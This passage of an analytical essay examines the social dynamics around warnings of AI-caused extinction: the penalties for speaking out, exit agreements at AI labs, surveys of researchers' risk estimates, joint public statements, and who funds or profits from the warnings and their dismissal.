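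People who do warn must value something else, such as the chance to help prevent a disaster. Suppose b is 20 points and G is zero. The eminent expert, with 20 points to lose, now speaks when she thinks it at least 50 per cent likely that the danger is real and that her warning will help. The little-known expert, with 5 points to lose, speaks at 20 per cent. If the eminent expert retires and cares a tenth as much about her colleagues' opinion, she has only 2 points to lose and speaks at about 9 per cent, even though her evidence has not changed.

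This suggests that the first people to speak will be retired, junior or about to leave. The prediction is weakest for junior people, who have little standing to lose but have a whole career ahead of them and need other people's recommendations. A tenured professor, by contrast, can be unpopular for decades and keep her salary. A model of a single decision leaves out these long-term effects.

Several well-known cases fit. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* lists people who left AI companies and voiced fears about safety before Coxon did. Hinton, who was 75, left Google in 2023. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, William Saunders and Steven Adler did something similar, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic early in 2026. But resignations get more news coverage than ordinary opinions, so a list of famous leavers can't show how many people gave the same warning and stayed.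 There are also clear exceptions. The computer scientist Stuart Russell was an eminent working professor when he gave the BBC's Reith Lectures on AI in 2021, and Hubinger was still employed at Anthropic when he published his estimate.

Where alarm is normal, the risk is reversed. At an institute whose founders fear extinction, for example, it is risky to call the fear baseless. If the model holds, a senior member who doubts the danger will stay quiet about it for longer than a visitor would.

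### Exit agreements and the right to warn

People who left OpenAI had a more concrete reason to stay silent. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and to keep the promise secret. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign, and said his equity was about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

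The agreements did not mention extinction, but they covered even minor criticism of the company, and it is hard to warn that a company is gambling with human lives without criticising it. After the report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed by the clause and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI then dropped the clause from its exit papers and released most former employees from the agreements. Kokotajlo no longer stood to lose his equity, though he had not known this would happen when he refused to sign.

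In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies not to enforce agreements to stay silent about risks, to let employees contact the board, regulators and outside experts anonymously, to support open criticism, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed. Five of the seven former OpenAI employees who signed gave their names, but none of the four current ones did. We would expect this difference if current employees feared the consequences more than former ones did, though eleven people who chose to sign a letter are a tiny and unusual sample.

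Penalties like these keep some people quiet and make those who speak anyway more believable. Kokotajlo's refusal was a costly signal, meaning a statement that gains credibility because the speaker gave something up, or was ready to, to make it. His listeners could reasonably conclude that he meant what he said about OpenAI, though his sincerity didn't show that he was right.

### Does embarrassment weaken a warning?

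Nate Soares thinks that people who fear extinction are partly to blame for the disbelief they meet. He argues that listeners are good at picking up social cues, so they will treat the belief that AI could kill everyone as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it. They are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker presents it as an obvious and serious threat. He particularly dislikes it when people who are really worried about extinction talk to politicians about a milder worry, such as AI-assisted bioweapons. In his view, the milder worry is often no more persuasive, and listeners can sense the evasion.

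Soares's evidence is mostly personal experience. He says that in meetings he attended with elected officials, most people spoke without the courage of their convictions, and colleagues were surprised when somebody spoke plainly and it worked. He also points to the endorsements for his book with Yudkowsky, which exceeded his expectations. These cases don't show whether people responded to the confident manner or to the argument itself. AI systems also improved quickly over the same years, which probably made officials more willing to listen to anyone on the subject. Soares reports no test in which the same speaker gave the same argument apologetically to half the audiences and confidently to the rest, though one would be easy enough to run.

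Soares accepts that candour can have drawbacks. In 2024 the governor of California vetoed SB-1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. Soares recalls advising the bill's supporters to present it openly as a response to the threat of extinction. He thought this would make the bill less likely to pass but would help public discussion more, although he says hindsight may have affected his memory.

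If Soares is right about social cues, they should work just as well for people who dispute the warning. A press secretary who laughs confidently at the question also shows her audience how to treat it. Confidence would then make people more persuasive whether or not they were correct, which is a reason for listeners to be wary of it.

Since the warnings became better known, suspicion has partly replaced ridicule. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. The attacker had joined the online forum of Pause AI, a campaign group, and written about 30 messages there. In *Are AI Doomers “Calling for Violence” Against AI CEOs*, Shapira says that he and other members were then accused of calling for violence. In the same discussion his guest, the short seller Steven Balik, defended having called Yudkowsky a kind of terrorist by citing Yudkowsky's mention of airstrikes in a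 2023 magazine article.

Others have questioned the motives of those who warn. The writer Robert Wright, whose essay Shapira lists in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, complained in May 2026 that a pro-AI lobby was smearing Krueger, the physicist Max Tegmark and Senator Bernie Sanders as stooges of China. After Coxon's resignation that September, Johnston (2026) collected attacks that called former employees and public figures paid agents of a left-wing or globalist campaign, in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*. These accounts all come from people who sympathise with the targets, but they do show that an AI researcher who speaks up now risks accusations of bad motives as well as ridicule.

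### What do sceptics say they pay?

Disputing the warnings can also put a person at odds with a group. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. It gathered more than 30,000 signatures and drew heartfelt criticism from many people who worked on AI policy. *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) described the quarrel as the beginnings of an "identity-based conflict" between people concerned with AI's present effects and those concerned with its future dangers. When an opinion marks somebody as a member of a group, she may lose friends if she changes it.

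Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, complains mainly of being left out. Philip Ball's essay in Prospect quotes her dismay at "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She made the complaint about the "sceptics box", and she objects to journalists deferring to people in the industry, whether they promise wonders or foresee doom. Ball's example is the *Newsnight* interview in which Hinton endorsed Hubinger's figure. The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Bender wants to hear from many more kinds of expert, partly to counter the technology companies' power.

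Her complaint closely resembles Krueger's objection that AI researchers dismissed outsiders who feared extinction, except that hers is about journalists dismissing outsiders who don't. In both cases, the speaker is judged on her credentials before anyone has weighed her argument. The label "sceptic" does further harm by presenting a linguist's knowledge of how language works as a mere attitude towards someone else's subject. Ball does not count how often broadcasters invited critics or how they introduced them, so the complaint rests on his and Bender's impressions, as Krueger's rests on his own.

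In September 2026 the psychiatrist and widely read blogger Scott Alexander used X to challenge the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate. Alexander, who has put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three, was angry about what he regarded as ridicule. He accused Pinker of saying, or boosting others who said, that people fear AI only because they are male, that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy, and that everyone should laugh them out of the room.

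In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined a formal debate because he considers such debates a spectator sport that rewards clever put-downs. He apologised for any unintended offence, praised Alexander's integrity, and denied ever having called him names. He stood by his claim that most stories of AI doom are preposterous, and said Alexander had mistaken an attack on an idea for an attack on a person. Alexander answered Pinker's arguments at length. He also called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable", and said it would be satisfying to read Pinker's own words to him on a stage and watch him squirm.

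Each man thus saw himself as the one under attack. Pinker's distinction between ideas and people is sound but hard to apply here. He had written, in a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), that the community worried about AI shares "a bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of two other movements. That is fair comment on how a group reasons, but its members could hardly avoid taking it personally. A charge of dishonour probably does little harm to a famous Harvard professor, but a lecturer without his security who saw the exchange might well keep her doubts about extinction to herself.

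Both men's predictions also counted against them. Alexander quoted Pinker's doubts from 2022 and 2023 about how far language models would improve, and pointed out that later models easily did the sums that earlier ones could not do. According to a September 2026 report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, Pinker had already admitted in his letter that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them.

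Pinker (2026) returned to the argument on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, opening with *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander had co-written. In one of its endings, an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Pinker remarked that 2027, which its authors had called their most likely year, was about six weeks away, although the killing in the story takes place in 2030. People who call extinction absurd without predicting what AI will be able to do, or who predict doom without naming a year, avoid this sort of embarrassment but give listeners less to check.

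### How could anyone measure the penalties?

Somebody who warns about AI extinction, or disputes the warning, is penalized if she loses a job, a grant, an invitation or a friend because of the side she took, whatever the quality of her argument. An angry reply is not necessarily a penalty, because people who make public claims should expect others to argue with them, sometimes rudely.

Economists have long measured discrimination by sending employers applications that differ in one detail. A researcher could use the same method here by sending out otherwise identical applications for AI jobs, some mentioning that the candidate signed a warning about extinction, some that she signed a rebuttal, and some neither. Comparing the reply rates would measure the hiring penalty for signing each statement, which would probably vary between university departments, frontier labs and safety institutes.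 There seems to be no published experiment of this kind.

Testing Bender's complaint would require counting who appears in the news and recording how presenters introduce them. The count would be easy to make but harder to judge, because you can't say that critics appear too seldom without deciding what share of experts they are, and the dispute is largely about who counts as an expert. Testing Lukyanov and Vlasova's prediction about senior people is also complicated, because eminent experts differ from junior ones both in what they stand to lose and in how often others act on their advice. Lukyanov and Vlasova suggest looking at committees whose members rotate for reasons unrelated to their standing.

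The simplest way to measure the penalties for speaking would be to survey AI researchers anonymously, including both those who worry about extinction and those who don't. In 2020 Critch and Krueger called for attention to whether AI researchers feel comfortable telling each other and the public what they honestly think, but left the work to social scientists. A survey would still miss people who had already left the field or never entered it. Public accounts of the penalties come from people who were evidently able to speak, including a contributor to New Scientist, a linguist whom journalists quote and a best-selling psychologist. It is much harder to find a doctoral student who dropped the subject after her supervisor joked about killer robots, or a safety researcher who has stopped believing in the danger but needs next year's grant.

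## Do AI researchers say in public what they believe in private?

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he said that AI executives choose their words to sound sensible in the press, but that he had heard the same people "express fear privately". In International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he also rejects many critics' suspicion that the fear is a marketing stunt. People outside the companies can't check those private conversations, but they can look at anonymous surveys of researchers and at joint statements that researchers sign.

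### Two surveys that asked different questions

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the best-known survey, from 2023, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The most quoted question was how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which adapted the question for an audience at Harvard, the researchers' median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent. The mean is much higher because some researchers gave very large figures.

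AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, the month Coxon resigned. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports that the median had risen to 10 per cent and the mean to 18.3 per cent. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent. These answers predate the AI developments of 2025 and 2026.

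In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) sorted 3,718 written answers into 51 categories. Only 3.4 per cent mentioned existential risk, the team's label for the fear that advanced AI could do catastrophic or irreversible harm. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and lost jobs.

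| | AI Impacts, 2023 | AI Impacts, 2024 | UCL, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People invited | Authors at six leading AI conferences and journals | The same six | Authors of AI papers posted on the preprint server arXiv since 2020 |
| Invitations sent | About 20,000 | 19,874 | 99,516 |
| Responses analysed | 2,778 | 1,580 | 4,260 |
| Question | Probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | The same | The one thing that most worries you |
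| Result | Median 5% | Median 10% | 3.4% named existential risk |

### Why both results can be true

A researcher may think AI has a 5 per cent chance of causing extinction some decades from now, and be almost certain that faked videos will disrupt the next election. If asked for her single biggest worry, she may well name the videos. The UCL team would count her among the 97 per cent who did not mention existential risk, while AI Impacts would count her among those who take it seriously.

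AI Impacts' respondents answered similarly. According to Portfolio, when the 2024 survey asked about developments over the next thirty years, some 83 per cent had substantial or extreme concern about AI making false information easier to spread, compared with 46 per cent for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. More of them worried about misinformation even though their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 10 per cent.

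The UCL figure also depends on how the team categorised the answers. "Alignment and control", the worry that AI systems won't do what people want, was a separate category with 4.0 per cent, and the loss of human agency or meaning was another with 1.0 per cent. AI Impacts asked about disempowerment as well as extinction, so some of these answers belong in a comparison with its survey. Adding both categories to the UCL figure gives at most 8.4 per cent, and probably a little less because one answer could fall into several categories. O'Donovan and colleagues did add up malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use, and reported that nearly 25 per cent of answers mentioned at least one of them. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, acknowledges that the 3 per cent "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group worried about control or alignment.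 She did most of the sorting, and says that subjective judgement shaped the categories.

Another UCL result is harder to reconcile with AI Impacts' numbers. 87 per cent of researchers said that AI's benefits outweigh or equal its risks, and 9 per cent said that the risks are greater. It's odd to give a technology a 10 per cent chance of ending humanity and still think that its benefits at least match its risks. Some researchers may expect benefits large enough to justify that risk, and others may not mean the number literally. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, says a common criticism is that people unused to probabilities may say 5 per cent when they mean something far smaller.

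A small poll suggests that many AI researchers find a major risk from AI plausible and also expect AI to do good. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026, after Coxon's warning had spread. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 64 per cent found it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Yet 48.5 per cent expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good, and only 29 per cent expected it to be bad. The poll asked about a "major risk", which may fall well short of extinction.

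### Does the question produce the answer?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read AI Impacts' 2023 questionnaire and declined to fill it in. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions were written from the point of view of an "AI-doomer". For some questions, respondents had to assume that somebody will eventually build a machine that outperforms people at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, because the survey invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

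The most quoted question refers only to "future AI advances", so Dietterich's point about assumptions does not apply to it. Grace answers the broader criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Half the respondents answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. Her team also asked the extinction question in several forms, and in 2023 the median answer to each was 5 or 10 per cent.

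Some other answers also depended heavily on the wording. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave 2042 as the year by which there is an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2098. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. People whose answers move by 56 years when the wording changes probably don't have settled probabilities in mind, which is a reason to treat their 10 per cent as a rough expression of concern.

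O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities at all. They argue that doing so treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and hides how diverse and uncertain their views are. Grace agrees that such guesses are not reliable forecasts. She wants them because people have often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and a survey can test that assumption even if all the probabilities are wrong.

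Each question also tends to produce a particular kind of headline. Almost any answer above zero to AI Impacts' question sounds alarming, because the outcome is the end of humanity. The UCL question makes almost any worry look marginal, because respondents had to choose from everything that could go wrong and no category reached 11 per cent. Only 4.5 per cent chose biased algorithms, for example, but more AI researchers may worry about them.

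### Who answers, who asks and who counts as an expert?

Most of the researchers invited to each survey did not take part. Grace says that 15 per cent of the people her team contacted in 2023 took part, against 4 per cent for UCL. The UCL team reports a response rate of 7.6 per cent, which counts everyone who started the survey. About 5.3 per cent of those invited finished it, and 4.3 per cent were included in the analysis, which required a completed survey and a ticked consent box. AI Impacts' response rate fell to 10 per cent in 2024.

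A low response rate matters if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. The Harvard event is an extreme example. Before it began, the audience put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 50.5 per cent on average, about three times the researchers' figure. The organisers had changed the question slightly, but they think part of the gap probably arose because people who come to an event about AI risk are already worried about it.

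Grace's team tried to prevent this by describing the topic as "the future of AI progress", paying respondents and sending many reminders. Hardly anyone who began the survey dropped out. Grace calculates that if the least worried 5 per cent had all dropped out, and the least worried 5 per cent of the rest had skipped the question, the median would still be 5 per cent.

That calculation leaves out the people who never replied. Suppose researchers who put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more were twice as likely as others to answer the 2024 survey. Their true share would then be about 34 per cent, rather than the 51 per cent in the survey. If they were three times as likely to answer, it would be about 26 per cent. A bias that large would change the headline figure, but about a quarter of the field would still put the chance that high.

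Grace's best evidence against a large bias comes from respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken part out of passion for the subject, yet their median in 2023 was also 5 per cent. This is reassuring about who replied, but less so about what the figure means, because many people who have thought little about the question may be repeating a number they have heard or choosing a small round one. In an informational cascade, people would repeat what they had heard, and the rise from 5 to 10 per cent in a year could reflect either new evidence or more talk.

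Critics also point to AI Impacts' funding, some of which came from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. Both support effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has increasingly focused on extinction by AI. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, told Scientific American that more and more people were reconsidering whether to let the movement set the agenda for AI. Grace replies that this kind of work is easy to fund, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money goes to respondents. She thinks it would be weird to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then introduce some on purpose.

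That deals with deliberate slanting, but funders and researchers may have more influence over the choice of survey questions. The UCL team has commitments too. One of its members is Jack Stilgoe, who has criticized rules built around "a future fantasy", and the team presents its result as a corrective to AI safety research's focus on speculative risks. Neither group hides its opinions, so readers can allow for them.

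The two teams also defined the field differently. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complains that AI Impacts left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. She ignored her own invitation because she doesn't answer strangers who ask her to do more work, and she suspects that such surveys attract junior people who get less email. The UCL team surveyed a wider group, including scientists who only apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it.

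Neither survey is much use for testing Coxon's claim, which was about the people who run frontier labs. AI Impacts thinks its survey probably under-represents researchers at those companies, since they publish less and less in the places from which it draws names. In UCL's survey, 77 per cent of respondents worked in universities or research organisations. Even a perfect sample of either population could almost entirely miss a group of a few hundred executives.

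### What would show that researchers hide their views?

The strongest hint of a gap between public and private opinion comes from the earliest survey. Grace says that the median probability researchers gave to an outcome like extinction has been at least 5 per cent in every survey since 2016. Many researchers were evidently willing to estimate this danger in a questionnaire even though their research agendas hardly discussed it, as Critch and Krueger noted in 2020.

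This could be preference falsification, or the researchers may have had no opinion until somebody asked. A researcher who has never thought about extinction, and who writes "5 per cent" because zero seems arrogant, is not concealing anything when she leaves it out of her papers. The answers of people who had given the matter little thought suggest there were many like her.

The surveys were also less private than a secret ballot. In the questionnaire for its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts promised to keep responses anonymous in the published data and told respondents that Grace would control the data. This protects a researcher from her head of department, but she may still shade her answer towards what she thinks the people running the survey want to hear.

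A direct test would randomly assign researchers to estimate the probability of extinction from AI either anonymously or in published answers under their own names. If the anonymous group gave higher estimates, researchers would be playing down their fears in public, and if it gave lower ones, they would be exaggerating them. Neither AI Impacts nor the UCL team set out to make this comparison.

Another method works even if respondents don't trust the promise of anonymity. The researcher gives half the sample four harmless statements and asks each person only how many they agree with. The other half gets the same four plus a fifth, such as "AI has at least a 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction". Respondents never reveal which statements they agree with. If the first group agrees with 1.9 statements on average and the second with 2.3, about 40 per cent of the second group must agree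 with the fifth. This method makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 people in each group, it could easily be out by nine percentage points in either direction.

It would also help to ask researchers what they think their colleagues believe. If they guessed that one colleague in ten gives extinction at least a 10 per cent chance, when about half say so anonymously, many would be keeping quiet for fear of disapproval that hardly exists. The same question would work in an institute where everyone seems alarmed.

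Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the arguments that guests made on Lex Fridman's podcast, a popular series of long interviews. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI, 106 were pessimistic, 87 were optimistic and only 16 were neutral. Anonymous answers are much less split into two camps. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that the middle half of AI Impacts' respondents in 2024 gave figures between 1 and 25 per cent. The contrast might mean that people sound surer in public than they feel, but podcast hosts also tend to invite guests with strong opinions. Koçak and colleagues warn that the reasoning people express may not match their private reasoning.

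### Why people sign together

A worried researcher may learn from an anonymous survey that half her field gives extinction at least a 10 per cent chance, but not whether her own colleagues do. A joint statement lists its signers by name, so she can see who shares her concern. It also makes speaking up less risky, because an employer can easily punish one engineer but would find it hard to punish five hundred.

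How an organiser collects signatures can matter as much as what people believe. In Granovetter's second crowd, one person spoke and the other 99 stayed silent, because each was waiting for at least two others. Suppose somebody privately offers these 100 people a letter and promises to publish it only if at least 50 sign. The fifty people with thresholds of 49 or lower can all safely sign, since their names will appear beside at least 49 others or not at all. Once the letter is out, the person with a threshold of 50 adds her name, then the person with a threshold of 51, and so on until all 100 have signed.

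A published list of names also creates what game theorists call common knowledge. Each signatory knows that the others are worried, and knows that they know she is worried too. She can then raise the subject at lunch without first finding out whether it is safe to do so.

Researchers can also feel pressure to sign. When most of a department has signed, a missing name gets noticed, and some people will sign to avoid awkward questions. The thousandth signature on a popular letter is therefore weaker evidence of the signer's beliefs than the first. A list of signatories also leaves out the people who read the letter and refused, so it cannot show what share of a profession agrees with it.

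### Four statements, from 2023 to 2026

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 called on AI labs to pause work on every system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, but the labs did not pause. Anyone could sign the letter, so its 30,000 signatures are little evidence of what researchers in particular believed. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports that critics thought the letter dwelt on speculative dangers and disregarded harms the industry was already causing.

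Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. It began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and put that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center said that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts shared the concern. Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's most cited computer scientists, signed it. So did company leaders, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*

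After the signed statement, it was harder to claim that only outsiders who didn't understand the technology feared extinction. But the statement did not commit its signatories to do anything, and their companies kept building more powerful systems. According to NDTV, campaigners do not think the signatories have done enough about the danger since.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement that made a stronger demand. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. Bengio and Hinton signed again, along with politicians and celebrities from left and right. Altman, who had signed the extinction statement, did not sign this one. When Coxon resigned eleven months later, he accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of racing towards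 superintelligence.

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* when it was published in July 2026, so none of them had to be the first to sign publicly. The 2024 open letter on the right to warn had only thirteen signatures, several of them anonymous. Employees were probably less afraid to speak by 2026, although the two texts contained different demands and the companies had hired many people since 2024.

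### Does a short text gain signatures by hiding disagreement?

Each claim added to a statement gives some people a reason not to sign it. If 70 per cent of researchers accept each of three claims, and accepting one has no bearing on accepting the others, only about 34 per cent will accept all three. The one-sentence statement of May 2023 gave no probability, date or remedy. People could therefore sign it honestly whether they put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent or 50, and whether they wanted to halt AI development or wanted their own company to build advanced AI first.

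AI Impacts' 2024 survey found disagreement among researchers that a broadly worded public statement could hide. 72 per cent of respondents wanted more research on AI safety, so a statement asking for that could have attracted most of the field. Asked what global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 29 per cent the current one and 34 per cent a slower one. A letter calling for any one of these would therefore have lost about two-thirds of respondents.

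A reader who sees hundreds of eminent names under a one-sentence statement may well conclude that experts agree about the danger. Hanania thinks people can usually trust an expert consensus, but says of AI Impacts' figures that "the field can't agree on anything". One of his readers replied that the spread of estimates matters less than it seems, because a 2 per cent and a 17 per cent chance of extinction call for very similar policies. On that view, governments can ignore the disagreement that the statement leaves out. The argument is weaker for a researcher who puts the chance at 0.1 per cent, and it doesn't help with the choice between pausing AI development and speeding it up.

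Long texts can hide agreement in much the same way. Bristow and colleagues point out that people who worry mainly about present harms and those who worry mainly about extinction support many of the same policy proposals. In March 2023 the two groups argued over which dangers the pause letter had put first. Legislators might have learned more from a sentence both groups could sign than from that argument.

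The organiser of a public statement could avoid a false impression of unity by asking each signatory to add a p(doom) and a preferred policy beside their name. Readers would then see the range of views that the anonymous surveys found, and who holds each one. Fewer people would sign, because a number is easier to ridicule than a sentence about global priorities, and those who did would have to choose their figures before seeing anyone else's.

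## Who gains from the warnings, and who gains from dismissing them?

The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement in 2023 so that worried experts would learn how many others shared their concern. Kuran and Sunstein would call its organisers availability entrepreneurs, meaning people who understand how beliefs spread and try to start a cascade. Such people work in governments, newsrooms, charities and companies, and some are altruists. Kuran and Sunstein think that many of them, perhaps most, more or less believe what they say. One of their examples is an anti-nuclear activist who is passionate about the danger because all her friends are too.

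People can also profit from a claim they make for honourable reasons. Every December, American journalists run stories about holiday suicides, often with information from suicide hotlines, although the suicide rate is not unusually high then. Americans also think about tax-deductible donations in December, so the stories help the hotlines raise money. Kuran and Sunstein suggest that the donations may prevent more deaths than the stories cause, and they don't accuse the hotlines of cynicism.

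Other availability entrepreneurs try to calm the public. Environmental groups used the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill to demand stricter rules, and oil and shipping companies responded by talking about the boy who cried wolf. The investor Marc Andreessen, who opposes AI regulation, explained the theory of availability cascades to his readers in *Availability Cascades*, which he wrote as pmarca. He told them that the size of a cascade, or its absence, can't show whether a topic is important. He is right, and by the same reasoning, a widespread belief that AI is harmless can't show that it is.

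### Who pays the campaigners?

Much of the money behind the warnings comes from a few rich donors, whose foundations publish many of their grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* covers $34.33 million in grants from one donor, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Six of the recipients campaign, publish forecasts or support journalism about AI.

| Organisation | Public work | Recommended in 2025 | Part that depended on matching donations |
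|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Forecasts, including *AI 2027* | $2,035,000 | $500,000 |
| AI Policy Institute | Opinion polls and advocacy | $1,635,000 | None |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Research and campaigning against superintelligence | $1,607,000 | $1,392,000 |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Support for journalists who cover AI | $783,000 | $200,000 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Lobbying | $772,000 | None |
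| Encode AI | Campaigns for AI laws | $516,000 | None |

These six grants add up to about $7.3 million, roughly a fifth of the total. Much of the rest was for research, including $1.5 million for SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, and $170,000 for a Cornell University laboratory that studies responsible AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has grown quickly. Its one round in 2019 distributed $2.01 million, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. For 2026 it planned to distribute between $20 million and $40 million.

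Grant assessors sometimes work for organizations that receive grants. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was one of twelve assessors in 2025, when his institute was recommended for funding. But his panel accounted for only $46,000 of the recommended amount, and a separate panel accounted for the other $1,561,000.

Tallinn also led Anthropic's first big funding round, of $124 million, in 2021. Some critics conclude that the groups he funds are working for the company. Rules that hampered Anthropic's rivals could make his stake more valuable, but the ban on superintelligence that Soares's institute wants would probably make it worth much less.

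The largest funder in the field is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy when it paid for part of AI Impacts' surveys. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), it directed more than $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, and its grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Those grants pay for research, not campaigns, although some of the researchers also warn the public. Open Philanthropy's list of AI risk grants includes $3.6 million for a study of AI trends at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a grant to Good Ancestors Policy for "Global Catastrophic Risks Advocacy".

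A funder can influence what the public hears even if all its grantees say only what they believe. In a call for proposals on AI governance, Coefficient Giving excluded work that was unlikely to matter much for global catastrophic risks, though it expected many strong applicants to disagree with its staff. A researcher who mainly worries about biased hiring software must therefore look for money elsewhere or explain how her work relates to catastrophe, while one who already fears catastrophe can apply without reframing her work and may end up with a full-time job talking about that risk.

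Salary is still a weak motive for many campaigners. Coefficient Giving's chief executive writes that some of the people he tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at big AI companies, and that his organisation won't match that pay. This applies only to people those companies would hire. A campaigner without such an offer may owe her career to the cause and would find it awkward to change her mind.

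### Does fear of extinction sell AI?

Jacob Coxon insisted that the fear inside the frontier labs was not a marketing stunt. Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, replies in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can be sincere and still be good advertising. He notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both hoped to go public at valuations of around a trillion dollars. Companies worth that much need to seem to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and a machine that could end civilisation sounds that powerful. He thinks the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to, so Coxon's sincerity wouldn't refute him.

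Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches and invests in AI, describes several incentives to warn of AI doom in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*. He writes that some entrepreneurs have used the supposed dangers of their technology to attract investors. He adds that alarm is an easy way to get attention and lets a company present its own product as the safe one. Ng has also watched people begin with mild statements, receive praise and grow more alarmist. In Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity’s end*, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an advisory council at OpenAI, says that talk of doom helps the labs recruit "certain types of folks".

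Warnings of extinction may attract investors and engineers even if they would put off customers. Companies rarely tell customers that their product might kill them, and Serazio's own research seems to support the view that dread doesn't sell subscriptions. He studied more than seventy commercials for AI and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. Even with customers, though, the warnings can make a chatbot seem more impressive without making it seem dangerous to use, because the labs say that the lethal systems lie in the future.

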